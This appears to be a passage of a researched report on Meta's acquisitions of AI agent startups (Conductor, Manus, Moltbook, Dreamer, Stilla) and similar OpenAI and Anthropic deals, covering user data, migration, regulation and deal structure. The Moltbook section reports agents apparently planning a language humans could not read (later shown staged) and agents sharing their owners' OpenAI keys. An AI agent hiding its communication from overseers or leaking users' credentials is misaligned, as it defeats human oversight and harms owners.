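All this might take a single developer an afternoon. A developer who ignored the notice would have lost the eleven edited files, the experiment and every conversation, but none of the work already on GitHub.

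### What Meta could do with users' data

In its announcement, Conductor promised not to sell user data or train on it, and to delete it as the products closed. It did not say when it would finish deleting the cloud data.

Before the deal, Conductor had already said in its privacy notice of 12 June 2026 that it did not use customer data from the app to train its own AI models or those of its providers. The notice distinguishes between two kinds of data, which a change of owner affects differently.

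Conductor itself decides how to use some personal data: names, email addresses, billing details, support messages and records of which features people use. The law calls such a company a controller. One use Conductor lists for this data is to "facilitate business transactions and reorganizations", which a buyer could reasonably read as permission to receive the customer list. Meta would not get card numbers this way, because the payment company Stripe handled those and Conductor did not keep them.

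Conductor calls itself a processor of the code and chats in Conductor Cloud, meaning that it handles them on customers' behalf and under their instructions. It could see this material, but its customer contracts restricted what it could do with it. A sale does not by itself remove those restrictions. Meta could not treat a customer's stored code as its own training data without breaking both the contracts and the promise in the announcement.

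Conductor says the notice is not a contract and creates no legal rights beyond those the law already provides. The notice also lets Conductor aggregate or anonymize personal data and use the result for other purposes. A company with sensitive code in the cloud should therefore rely more on its own contract with Conductor than on the notice or a farewell post.

For developers who want to keep their code away from Meta, the choice of agent may matter more than the change of owner. Conductor says that when a user connects an outside model provider, the user's contract with that provider determines whether it can train on the data. A developer who uses Claude Code in Conductor sends code to Anthropic under Anthropic's terms, whoever owns the app, while one who selects Muse Code sends it to Meta under Meta's terms. Meta had been charging extra if customers wanted it to keep none of their data.

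### Why leaving was fairly cheap

After Conductor raised its Series A, one developer in an online discussion praised the app but asked how the company could be worth so much when Anthropic could easily copy it. Another replied that people would pay for a good way to organise agents, but agreed that the company's position looked fragile. Because the app was easy to copy, it was also easy for users to leave.

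Cloud customers who left Conductor kept their code repositories and agent accounts. According to Conductor's *Set up cloud*, they needed a GitHub repository and a subscription or API key for at least one agent before starting. On the Mac, Conductor by default used the login that Claude Code or Codex had already saved there, so the same agent would work in an ordinary terminal without a new account.

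Local workspaces were just as easy to take over. Each is an ordinary folder, and Conductor gives it a lasting city name partly so that other programs can find it. A user could quit Conductor, open the folder in a terminal and start Claude Code on the same branch. The agent would no longer get Conductor's standing instructions about workspaces and how to handle steps such as opening a pull request, but most of these instructions matter little outside the app.

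Cloud customers also had little time to become dependent on the service or build up scripts around it, since even the API was only about 15 weeks old when Conductor announced the closure.

### What was hard to replace

Teams would have missed the shared workspaces most. Conductor let people browse a whole organisation's work, follow particular workspaces and reassign them. From 23 October, agents in shared chats could also identify who had sent each message. A new colleague could get the code from Git, but would have to work out from the commits why the agent had chosen one approach over another.

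The closure would also have broken two kinds of link, even if someone had saved the underlying chat. Conductor gave cloud workspaces numbers, such as W-123, and links that people could paste into pull requests or project trackers. It also provided web addresses where colleagues could try a running version of the software.

Automated work would have taken the most rebuilding. According to Conductor, a script running in a cloud workspace could find the address of Conductor's API and, in some workspaces, an access token. Another provider would have different addresses, commands and rules for starting machines. A team would also have had to rebuild its shared template, which could contain up to 50 repositories along with their software and secrets.

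### The substitutes

The cheapest replacement for local Conductor is to create git worktrees by hand. For the discount task in the earlier shop example, a developer would type:

`git worktree add -b discount-codes ../shop-discounts`

This creates a folder called `shop-discounts` with its own branch. The developer then installs the project's dependencies there, copies in the local settings and starts an agent. This method is free and works with any agent that runs in a terminal. The developer has to keep track of the terminals, choose network ports and delete old folders, which is manageable for two or three agents but tedious for ten.

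The companies that make the agents offer more convenient options. Besides Claude Code's worktree option, Anthropic has an experimental feature called agent teams, which Conductor's users could already turn on inside the app. OpenAI introduced Codex in May 2025 as a cloud service that could work on many tasks at once. Cursor added parallel agents in separate worktrees that October. For someone leaving Conductor Cloud, the closest match is an agent maker's own cloud service, because its agents can keep running after the user closes their laptop.

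The drawback is that each company builds its tools around its own agent. A developer who liked to give one task to Claude Code and the next to Codex would again have to switch between apps with different review screens. That matters less to developers who had settled on one agent, but they perhaps had the least reason to stay with Conductor.

Independent apps come closest to the original Mac app. One, Atlas, also gives each task a worktree, and passes the workspace's name, folder and port number to the user's scripts. Ports start at 3000 and go up by ten for each new workspace. Atlas' *scripts* describes a compatibility setting that supplies the same information under Conductor's variable names. With this setting, scripts written for local Conductor could run in Atlas with few or no changes.

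That description comes from the product's maker, so a developer should test it before switching. The setting would be of little help to teams that had built on the cloud API, because their scripts call Conductor's servers, which Atlas cannot supply even though it can copy the names the scripts look for.

GitKraken was openly trying to win over Conductor's users with Kepler. Developers considering Kepler should try it on a real project before trusting GitKraken's own comparison. Moving to another small company's app exposes them to another sale, and a large user base does not prevent one, since Cursor was also due to be sold. Whichever app they use, developers are safest keeping setup scripts in the repository and pushing work often.

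### Users who left before the reversal

GitKraken, a competitor, wrote of the closure, "If Conductor was your main tool, this kind of sucks." Its post does not show how many users agreed. User complaints may explain Holtz's change of mind, but neither Conductor nor Meta has said so. Neither company has published how many people exported their data or left.

Developers who had waited probably lost nothing, but those who had promptly followed Conductor's advice had spent time on a move that turned out to be unnecessary. Some may also have paid for another tool. Conductor's two-sentence update offered them no compensation and did not mention the promised refunds, so it is unclear whether subscribers who stayed also received refunds.

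Most could return without much trouble if the cloud service was open to them. A cloud workspace starts from a repository and a branch, so a developer who had pushed everything to GitHub could create a new one and continue. Chats were harder to restore because Conductor had described a transfer from the cloud to the Mac, but its update gave no instructions for moving a conversation the other way. Developers who had cancelled their old keys would also have to enter new ones.

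People who had decided not to return could no longer count on Conductor deleting their data automatically in November or early 2027. Conductor had promised to do so as part of closing, and it was no longer closing. Its promise not to sell the data or train on it did not depend on the closure. Anyone who wants old cloud chats deleted should now ask. People who used an employer's account should ask the employer, because Conductor says it generally cannot respond to individuals about data it processes for a customer.

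## Meta's purchase of Manus

Ten months before the Conductor deal, Meta bought Manus, another startup that built agents on other companies' models, and that time it promised to keep the product open. Manus announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta. Four months later, China ordered the companies to undo the deal, and by September 2026 Manus was independent again.

### An agent for office work

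Manus is a general-purpose agent that does research, data analysis and other computer work as well as programming. For example, if a user asks it to compare the prices of twenty suppliers, Manus starts a virtual machine in the cloud, opens a browser, visits the suppliers' websites, writes code to sort the results and returns a report. At its launch in March 2025, it divided such work among several agents and relied on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and some open-source tools, according to The Decoder's *Meta pays $3 billion for Manus AI* (2025).

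On 17 December 2025, eight months after launch, Manus said it had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions. Usage charges and other income brought the total to more than $125 million a year. Revenue had been growing by over 20% a month since the release of version 1.5. Meta said Manus served "millions of users and businesses", but neither company said how many paid.

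Those figures are for revenue, and Manus probably also had large costs. It said its agents had processed 147 trillion tokens and created 80 million virtual computers. Manus sold its own plans, at $19 to $199 a month according to the research firm Sacra, and presumably paid for the models out of that income, whereas Conductor's users paid the model companies directly.

### What Meta paid and promised

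Meta did not disclose the price. Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025) put it at more than $2 billion and said the two sides agreed in about ten days. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported $2.5 billion plus $500 million to retain employees. Both prices are at least four times the company's valuation of about $500 million in April 2025, when the American investor Benchmark led a funding round.

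Meta said it would keep selling the Manus service and build the technology into its own products, including the Meta AI assistant. Manus told customers it would continue to operate from Singapore and sell subscriptions through its own app and website. Its chief executive, Xiao Hong, said the company was joining Meta "without changing how Manus works or how decisions are made".

The Manus team was to develop agents for Meta's consumer and business products. Xiao became a vice-president and was to report to Javier Olivan, Meta's chief operating officer, according to The Decoder. This reporting line put Manus outside Meta Superintelligence Labs.

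Meta kept its promise to customers in the months that followed. Two days after the sale, Manus announced on its blog a connection to the messaging service Slack, and on 12 January it announced a tool for taking meeting minutes. In June Bloomberg (2026) found that Manus was still adding features, and that users could connect it to Instagram and Meta's Ads Manager, where businesses run their ads.

### From China to Singapore

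Xiao founded Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, in 2022, and it had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. The US Treasury examined whether Benchmark's investment broke American restrictions on funding Chinese AI companies. In May 2025 the three founders moved to Singapore, and by July the company had closed its China team of several dozen people. It also shelved a plan to launch a Chinese version with Alibaba.

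According to GDN Online, re-incorporating in Singapore allowed Butterfly Effect to get around both the American restrictions and China's rules on moving intellectual property and capital abroad. In Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025), a Meta spokesperson said Manus would have no Chinese owners after the deal and would end its services and operations in China.

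These assurances may have helped in Washington but gave Beijing more reason to object. The Decoder reported that some Chinese officials had held up Manus as proof of the country's strength in AI and now worried that the United States was acquiring technology that Chinese engineers had built.

### The review and the order

China's Ministry of Commerce announced on 8 January 2026 that it would assess and investigate the acquisition, Cash and Xu reported for Reuters. Its spokesperson, He Yadong, said the ministry would check whether the deal complied with the rules on technology imports and exports and on outbound investment, according to Caixin Global's *China to Review Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus* (2026). The review was therefore mainly about whether something had left China without permission.

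Quartz (2026) reported that in March Meta said that the deal met all legal requirements and that it expected the review to end well. That month, China barred Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao, the company's chief scientist, from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*.

On 27 April, a different agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. The NDRC is China's top economic planning body. Its statement was one line long and did not name Meta, according to an Associated Press report published by OPB, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) named Meta in its report on the decision.

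The legal basis had apparently changed too. The NDRC office that issued the order reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. The law firm O'Melveny infers that the authorities relied on China's security review measures, which took effect in 2021. Those measures cover foreign investment in China, whereas the ministry had asked about technology and money leaving the country. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) calls the order probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under the measures.

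Formally, though, the deal was not the sale of a Chinese company. The buyer was American and the company that ran Manus was registered in Singapore, as a commentary published by the legal directory Chambers points out. The NDRC's order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company. O'Melveny takes this wording as a sign that the agency was concerned with the underlying Chinese business, despite the Singapore registration.

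That is plausible, but the NDRC gave no reasons. It may have objected to the sale of code written in China, to the founders' move without approval, or to both. Critics call such moves "Singapore-washing", meaning that a Chinese company relocates on paper but keeps working ties to China. In China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026), Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies describes the case as a signal that China will not tolerate companies getting around its rules.

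Meta said that "the transaction complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected an appropriate resolution, according to a Reuters report carried by Q101.9 FM.

### Undoing a finished deal

By then, Manus staff had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, and three of the startup's early investors, Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, had received their money, according to Bloomberg. This made the purchase harder to undo, but China had considerable leverage because two of the founders could not leave the country and those three investors were Chinese.

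Meta first separated the two companies' systems. Stan (2026) reported on 11 June, in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, that Meta had put up a data firewall and told staff to "sunset" Manus. "Sunset" probably meant phasing out its use inside Meta, since the public service stayed open and was still getting new features that week.

Manus also needed a buyer, and Stan reported that the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy it back. A week later, the early investors were planning to pay $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026), which cited The Information. On 12 August, Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported that Tencent and other former shareholders had bought Manus back. The reports give $2 billion only as a planned price, so it is unclear whether Meta recovered everything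 it had spent.

### What paying customers went through

Customers had noticed little of this until 11 August, when Manus published *A Note to Our Users* (2026). It said Manus would delete data that "certain users" had generated since 29 December 2025, the day Meta bought the company. Those users had until the morning of 23 August, Singapore time, to back up their data. They would then lose access for two days, while other users could keep using Manus, and could restore their data from 25 August.

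How much an affected customer lost depended on when they had joined. Manus' *Service Change Overview* (2026) set out these rules for individual accounts.

| Account | Subscription | What Manus deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Opened before the sale, with a plan that also began before it | Continued, with a month's worth of extra credits | Tasks created or updated since the sale |
| Opened before the sale, with a plan that began later | Cancelled with a partial refund, then free until the deletion | Tasks created or updated since the sale |
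| Opened after the sale, or with an email address changed since | Cancelled with a partial refund, then free until the deletion | The whole account |

Suppose a consultant subscribed in June 2025 and a colleague in March 2026, and Manus told both that they were affected. The consultant would keep the account and plan but, without a backup, would lose this year's tasks, including any older task reopened since the sale. The colleague would have to save the account details as well as the tasks, because Manus could not restore the tasks without them. Both would have to back up again if they made anything after their last backup.

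If a team's owner had opened an affected account after the sale, Manus would also delete the entire team, including members whose accounts dated from before the sale. Only the owner could back up and restore the team's work, so the other members depended on the owner to read the notice.

Manus said the deletion was necessary "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions" and ruled out a data breach as the cause. Subscription Insider's *Manus Service Change Brings Refunds, Data Deletion and Outage* noted that the company did not identify the jurisdictions or the legal requirement.

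The notice period was about twelve days, four fewer than Conductor later gave its cloud users before deletion. Manus customers could restore their backups to the same service two days later, with no final deadline, but Conductor's cloud users were told not to expect their service to return.

### Manus at the end of 2026

Manus formally resumed independent operation on 1 September. Four weeks later it released Manus 2.0 for users outside China, along with Cue, an assistant for personal tasks, according to ifeng's *Manus母公司官宣完成超5亿美元融资，江西籍创始人重启国内布局* (2026). Cue gives agents their own phone numbers and digital wallets, with spending limits that the user sets.

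On 8 October Butterfly Effect said it had raised more than $500 million. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars, names Boyu Capital and IDG Capital as the lead investors, with Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also investing. The company did not disclose its valuation. It had reportedly been seeking a valuation of $4 billion, about twice what Meta had agreed to pay, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026).

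Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reported that China has also lifted its travel ban on Xiao. Manus, which left China in 2025, is now assembling a team there to develop a product for the Chinese market. In October it advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing. On 30 November Xiao registered a new software company in Beijing, according to Eastmoney's *Manus创始人在北京成立蝴蝶新生科技公司* (2026). The new company has registered capital of only 1,000 yuan, and it is not yet clear whether it is connected to Manus.

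### Whether it was an acquihire

The price alone does not rule out an acquihire. If Manus had 100 employees, for example, $2 billion would be $20 million each, and Meta had offered some individual researchers far more. How the money was divided is more informative. According to the Wall Street Journal, $2.5 billion went to Manus's owners and $500 million was for keeping staff, so about five-sixths of the total did not depend on employees staying. Some of the owners' share presumably went to the founders, whom Meta also wanted to keep.

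The product could justify much of that price. The $2.5 billion was 20 times Manus's yearly revenue, which is expensive unless a business is growing quickly. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue rose from $127 million at the end of 2025 to $450 million in June 2026. If that outside estimate is about right, sales grew by some 23% a month while Meta owned the company, and the price was less than six times annualised revenue by the time the two separated.

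Meta's placement of the staff is more ambiguous. Meta moved them into its own offices and wanted them to build agents for its consumer and business products, as a buyer would with a team it had hired. Manus also depended on models that any competitor could use, so a large part of what Meta was buying was the people who knew how to get good results from those models. But Xiao reported to the head of operations, whereas Conductor's team went to Meta Superintelligence Labs. The Decoder took the reporting line as a sign that Meta wanted Manus more as a product than as a research project.

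Meta's conduct supports that view. It kept selling subscriptions, and the service continued to improve until the separation. The purchase was therefore not an acquihire, although Meta clearly valued the team. It is unclear whether Meta would have kept a separate Manus app for years, because China intervened before Meta had to choose between that app and Meta AI.

### The five facts

| Question | Manus |
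|---|---|
| Price | Undisclosed. Reports range from just over $2 billion to $3 billion, including $500 million to retain staff. |
| Where the team went | Meta's Singapore offices, with Xiao reporting to the chief operating officer. The team left Meta when the deal was undone. |
| What happened to the product | It stayed on sale and kept gaining features. |
| Notice to users | No closure. Affected users had about twelve days to back up their data before the August 2026 deletion. |
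| How matters stand now | Independent since September 2026, with more than $500 million in new funding and a team forming in Beijing. |

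## Meta's purchases of Moltbook and Dreamer

In March 2026, while China was still reviewing the Manus deal, Meta took on two more teams that worked on agents. It bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and hired the staff of Dreamer, a service for building personal agents, without buying the company. Both teams went to Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Conductor's team would join in November.

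### How the two deals became public

Meta said on 10 March that it had agreed to acquire Moltbook, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Meta did not disclose the price. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reported that the purchase would close in mid-March and that the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, would start at Meta on 16 March. Meta's spokesperson praised the team's approach to "connecting agents through an always-on directory" but did not say what would happen to the site.

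Thirteen days later, on the morning of 23 March, Alexandr Wang, who runs the labs, announced the Dreamer deal to Meta's staff in an internal post, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026). Dreamer's chief executive, David Singleton, announced it publicly. PYMNTS's *Meta Recruits Dreamer Team to Scale Personalized AI Agents* reported that he and his team wrote that they were joining Meta and licensing their technology to it. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the licence was non-exclusive and that Dreamer would remain a separate legal entity. Meta therefore bought Moltbook but not Dreamer, although headlines treated the two deals similarly.

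### How Moltbook worked

Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a forum where agents could post, comment and vote while people could only read. It resembled Reddit, with thousands of topic pages called "submolts". Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model use other software on its owner's behalf.

The owner first writes a few text files for the agent. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), these files set its beliefs, personality and posting rules, and help it carry on from one session to the next. The agent then wakes on a timer, typically every four hours or more. It reads new posts, decides whether to write something and goes dormant again.

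An owner might describe an agent as a grumpy gardener who distrusts fertiliser and then leave it alone. The language model would write every post, but the owner would have chosen the subject and the tone. Another owner might tell an identical agent to publish a particular complaint immediately. Readers of the site could not tell whether an owner had ordered a particular post.

More than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within three days. They debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion based on crustaceans and appeared to plan a language that people could not read. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which machines would outgrow human control.

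### An open database

Schlicht said he had written none of the site's code because an AI assistant had built it. Within days, the security firm Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's entire database.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that researchers found a key to Moltbook's database in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Supabase, which provided the database, lets websites publish such a key if they also set rules for which records each visitor can read or edit. Moltbook had not set those rules, so anyone with the key had an administrator's powers.

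The database held 1.5 million access tokens, each of which let its holder post as one of the agents. It also held about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. In some conversations, agents had shared their owners' OpenAI keys, so the fault could have cost those owners money on an unrelated service.

Wiz contacted Schlicht on the evening of 31 January, and he fixed the vulnerabilities in several rounds, finishing a little over three hours later. The first fixes protected the private records, but Wiz could still edit any public post and changed one to demonstrate this. Moltbook then went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's key.

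### How many posts came from agents

The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Nothing stopped an owner from registering thousands more with a short script. People could also post directly while posing as agents, and Gal Nagli of Wiz said there was no way to check which posts people had written, Fortune (2026) reported.

Some of the most alarming material was false. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* found that many of the most popular posts on X about the site were fake. According to The Next Web, a person using a stolen agent account staged the famous post about a secret language.

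In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to measure human influence from the timing of posts. Li reasoned that an agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who steps in will make them uneven. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours scores about 0.1, and one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 21 hours scores about 1.4.

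| Score | Li's interpretation | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Influenced by a person | 54.8% |

Li also traced six viral stories from the site to their first authors, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

These percentages describe only the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times, fewer than one in five of the agents in the data. An agent could also post irregularly because its owner's computer was off or because it found little to answer. Li's best check was the shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterward, 87.7% had irregular timing, a much higher share than usual. That supports the idea that irregular agents had attentive owners, but it doesn't show that those owners dictated their agents' posts. Li also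 found no link between an agent's timing and signs of promotion or prompting in its posts.

According to DW, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the comments came too fast for people to have written the posts word for word. Volume alone is weak evidence, because the site received nearly 43,000 posts a day at the end of January, or about two and a half per owner, which people could have typed. Speed is better evidence, since four accounts in Li's data produced 32% of all comments, with less than a second between their coordinated actions. But those accounts were a bot farm, so they are little evidence that the site was a society of independent agents. Most likely, software wrote the bulk of the text and people chose many of its topics.

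### What Meta got from Moltbook

These findings make it unlikely that Meta bought Moltbook for its audience. The number of agents was a poor measure of that audience, and the agents barely talked to each other, since 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. The code was not worth much either, because an AI assistant had written it and left the database open. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had said before the deal that he did not find the site "particularly interesting".

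Meta's own statement suggests that it bought Moltbook for the directory. An agent booking a table for someone, for example, needs to find the restaurant's agent, send it a message and verify that it belongs to the restaurant. Moltbook had shown that large numbers of agents could register in one place and exchange messages, but it had failed badly at proving who was behind them. Meta would have to rebuild that part, so the founders and their idea were probably worth more to it than the existing site.

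Meta may also have wanted to keep up with OpenAI, which had hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, in February. That would explain why Meta bought Moltbook within six weeks of its launch, although the company did not give this as a reason.

### What happened to the site and its users

Meta kept Moltbook open but changed its terms almost immediately. By 16 March, new terms made owners fully responsible for whatever their agents did, according to Digital Today, which cited Business Insider. The terms also set a minimum age of 13 and offered no guarantee that what agents wrote was reliable. One user reported that Moltbook had cancelled all agents' keys again. To get a new key, an owner had to accept the terms and verify that they were human.

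An owner whose agent had posted something defamatory, for example, could now less easily blame the software. The human check also dealt with one of the site's oldest faults by linking each verified agent to a person, but it could not show who had written a particular post.

Moltbook stayed active after the change of owner. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) recorded activity there until 14 April and describes March and April as a steady period, with a median of 20,421 posts a day. Much of this was junk. Over the full eleven weeks of records, 14.3% of posts repeated a title that the same agent had already used. About 64% matched search patterns for cryptocurrency, though the patterns were broad and probably caught some posts by mistake.

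On 6 June Moltbook's homepage listed almost 2.9 million registered agents, of which only 206,839 (7%) had a verified human owner. The verified count is more meaningful than the 1.5 million the site advertised in February. Moltbook is still online nine months after the sale.

The Moltbook purchase still looks mainly like an acquihire. Meta wanted two founders and a concept, and a simple forum costs a company Meta's size very little to run. Conductor may also cost Meta little to run, so its survival after 12 November does not prove that Meta wanted the app more than the people who made it.

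### What Dreamer made

Dreamer let people without programming skills build agents by describing them in everyday language. The agents could manage email, keep a schedule, plan trips or help with studying, according to The Decoder. For example, a parent might ask for an agent that finds school notices in the week's email and adds the dates to a calendar.

Dreamer called its product an operating system for agents and the apps built around them. A phone's operating system gives every app a standard way to use the camera or send a notification, so developers do not each have to build those parts. Dreamer wanted to do the same for agents.

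Singleton had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. According to heise online's *Meta Platforms strengthens AI initiative with return of notable former employees*, he founded Dreamer in 2024 with Hugo Barra, a former Google executive who had run Facebook's virtual reality business, Oculus, from 2017 and left Meta in 2021. A third co-founder, Nicholas Jitkoff, had been a design director at Figma, which makes design software. Clauday's *Meta Acqui-Hires Dreamer* reported that the startup had raised $56 million.

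Dreamer released its first public test version about five weeks before the deal, and Singleton said it already had thousands of users. The founders had shown it to Mark Zuckerberg and Nat Friedman. Singleton said they all believed that billions of people should be able to make software for their own needs.

That ambition suits a company with billions of users much better than a small startup. But Dreamer had not had time to show whether people would keep using its agents or pay for them, so Meta was relying mostly on the founders' records and the demonstration. The Decoder concluded that Meta was "almost certainly after the talent more than anything else", which seems right.

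### Buying a company or hiring its team

When Meta buys a company, it pays the shareholders and takes over everything the company has, including its debts and legal problems. In the Dreamer deal, Meta instead needed an employment contract with each person it hired and a licence from Dreamer, which still belongs to its shareholders.

| | Buying the company, as with Moltbook | Hiring the team under a licence, as with Dreamer |
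|---|---|---|
| What Meta receives | The company, with its product, contracts and debts | The employees who accept its offers, and the right to use the technology |
| Whom Meta pays | The shareholders | The startup for the licence, and the employees as its own staff |
| Who else can use the technology | Only those whom Meta allows | Anyone to whom the startup also licenses it |
| Who is responsible to users | The company, now under Meta's control | The startup, which has lost its team |

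#### Investors

Investors in a startup usually make money when someone buys their shares. If a large company hires the staff instead, the investors keep shares in a business that may no longer be able to make anything. They then depend on the licence fee, which the startup can pass on to them.

One person familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that Dreamer's investors would receive more than they had put in, according to SiliconANGLE. If the whole $56 million came from investors, they would receive more than that in total. Meta may not have supplied all of it, because Dreamer could also return money it had not spent. If Dreamer had $30 million left, for example, a licence fee of a little over $26 million would have covered the rest.

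This kind of deal can still create a conflict of interest between founders and their investors. The founders negotiate their own pay with the buyer at the same time as the licence fee, and the other shareholders lose any money that the buyer moves from the fee to the founders' pay. A promise to repay investors in full makes it easier for them to agree.

#### Regulators

The Decoder suggested that Meta probably chose a licence to avoid antitrust scrutiny. American law requires companies to notify the competition authorities before large purchases of shares or assets. Hiring people does not count as such a purchase, and a non-exclusive licence normally does not either, because the seller can still use the technology and license it to others.

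Regulators can still review a deal structured as a licence. In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had in effect carried out a merger when it hired most of the AI startup Inflection's staff and licensed its technology. The authority then cleared the deal.

The Decoder's explanation is plausible, even though Meta had agreed to buy Moltbook outright less than two weeks earlier and expected to complete the purchase within days. Moltbook was six weeks old and probably cheap enough that the purchase needed no notification. Dreamer had experienced founders and $56 million in funding, so buying it might well have crossed the notification threshold and forced Meta to wait.

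Meta may have had other reasons to prefer a licence. Dreamer's agents worked with people's email and calendars, and a buyer would have inherited any legal claims over the agents' mistakes. The Manus review was also under way, and a regulator that objects to a purchase can order the buyer to return the company. Under the licence, Meta had no Dreamer shares to return, and no authority could easily make engineers go back to their old employer.

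#### Users

Users of a purchased product normally keep the same contract, but the new owner decides on any later changes. Moltbook's users had to accept new terms within a week of Meta's purchase.

Dreamer's users still had their agreement with Dreamer, and Meta's licence to use its technology did not by itself entitle Meta to their email or the agents they had built. Meta did not own the service, so nothing Dreamer had told its users obliged Meta to keep it running. But the people who knew how to fix the product or answer a complaint had gone to work for Meta.

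It is unclear what happened to the test version after March. Dreamer's entire team joined Meta, according to The Decoder, and a service with access to private email needs constant security work. Dreamer therefore probably closed it or stopped developing it, unless the team kept maintaining it at Meta. Anyone who had connected an email account had good reason to disconnect it. Conductor's users were better off because they had closing dates and a way to export their data.

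### Stilla

Meta bought at least one more startup for its agent business before Conductor. Fischer's *Scoop* (2026) reported in Axios on 9 September that Meta had acquired Stilla.ai, a Swedish company, as part of a push to bring its AI into business messaging. MediaPost's *Meta Acquires Swedish AI Startup To Boost Automated Business Messaging* (2026) connected the purchase with Meta's attempts to earn money from agents, which were costing it billions. Siavash Ghorbani and Kaj Drobin founded Stilla, which Meta assigned to Meta Business Agent, its product for automating companies' conversations with customers. Meta therefore had a more immediate commercial use for Stilla than for Moltbook or Dreamer. The price is undisclosed, and it is unclear whether Stilla's own product stayed available.

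### The five facts

| Question | Moltbook | Dreamer | Stilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Undisclosed | Undisclosed. Investors reportedly received more than they had put in. | Undisclosed |
| Where the team went | Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta Business Agent |
| What happened to the product | It stayed open under new terms. | Meta licensed the technology. The fate of the test version is unclear. | Unclear |
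| Notice to users | No closure. New terms came within a week of the announcement. | Unclear | Unclear |
| How matters stand now | Online and owned by Meta | A separate company under the deal's terms, without its original team | Owned by Meta |

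## What happened to developer tools bought by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have also bought small companies that make developer tools and closed some of the products, so Meta's original plan for Conductor was not unusual. Three startups, Cirrus Labs, Stainless and Instant, announced closures when their teams joined OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026. But Anthropic has kept developing Bun, a free program for running JavaScript that it bought in December 2025. On 4 November 2026, the day Conductor announced its sale, OpenAI agreed to buy Pierre Computer Company and said customers could keep using its paid service.

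### Pierre's code storage

Pierre Computer Company launched Code Storage in October 2025 for apps that write software for their own customers. Such an app may need thousands of new repositories a day, while GitHub suits people who open an account and create repositories one at a time. The company's *Introducing Code.Storage* (2025) describes the product as a "white-label" git service, meaning the app's customers never see Pierre's name.

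Suppose a bakery owner asks a website-building app for a new site. The app creates a repository in Code Storage, and its agent saves the first version there as a commit. Each later request adds another commit, so if the owner dislikes the new menu page, the app can bring back the old one. The agent must fetch the code before changing it, so slow retrieval holds up every edit. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer* that Code Storage helped the AI startup Lovable cut its code retrieval delay by about 70%.

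Pierre also makes two free libraries of ready-made code that other programs can include. Trees displays a project's folders in a sidebar, and Diffs shows which lines have changed. OpenAI's Codex app already used both before the purchase.

OpenAI plans to build Code Storage's features into Codex and keep the libraries open source. Customers "can continue using Code Storage after the acquisition closes" while that work goes on, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026). OpenAI (2026) did not say whether it would keep running Code Storage separately once Codex had the same features. Customers could copy their repositories to another git host with their full history, but would have to rewrite the parts of their apps that call Code Storage.

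It is too early to test the promise because the deal needs regulatory approval and neither company has announced that it has closed. Pierre remains independent until the deal closes.

### Ona's cloud sandboxes

Ona, formerly called Gitpod, runs coding agents in isolated cloud environments called sandboxes. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires AI agent orchestration startup Ona* (2026), the agents keep working after the developer's computer is switched off. Conductor Cloud also offered this, but Ona can run agents in the customer's own cloud account. For example, a bank could let an agent repair its payment software there, and the bank could decide which passwords the agent may use and keep a log of what it does.

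OpenAI announced its purchase of Ona on 11 June 2026 without giving a price. It said Ona had helped 2 million developers work in the cloud and that Ona's team would join the Codex team. OpenAI wanted Codex to handle jobs lasting hours or days inside a customer's own systems.

Ona promised to "continue supporting customers under our existing commitments", but only until the deal closed, which happened on 10 August, 60 days after the announcement. Neither company had publicly promised anything about the service after that date, although a change of owner does not normally cancel a customer's contract.

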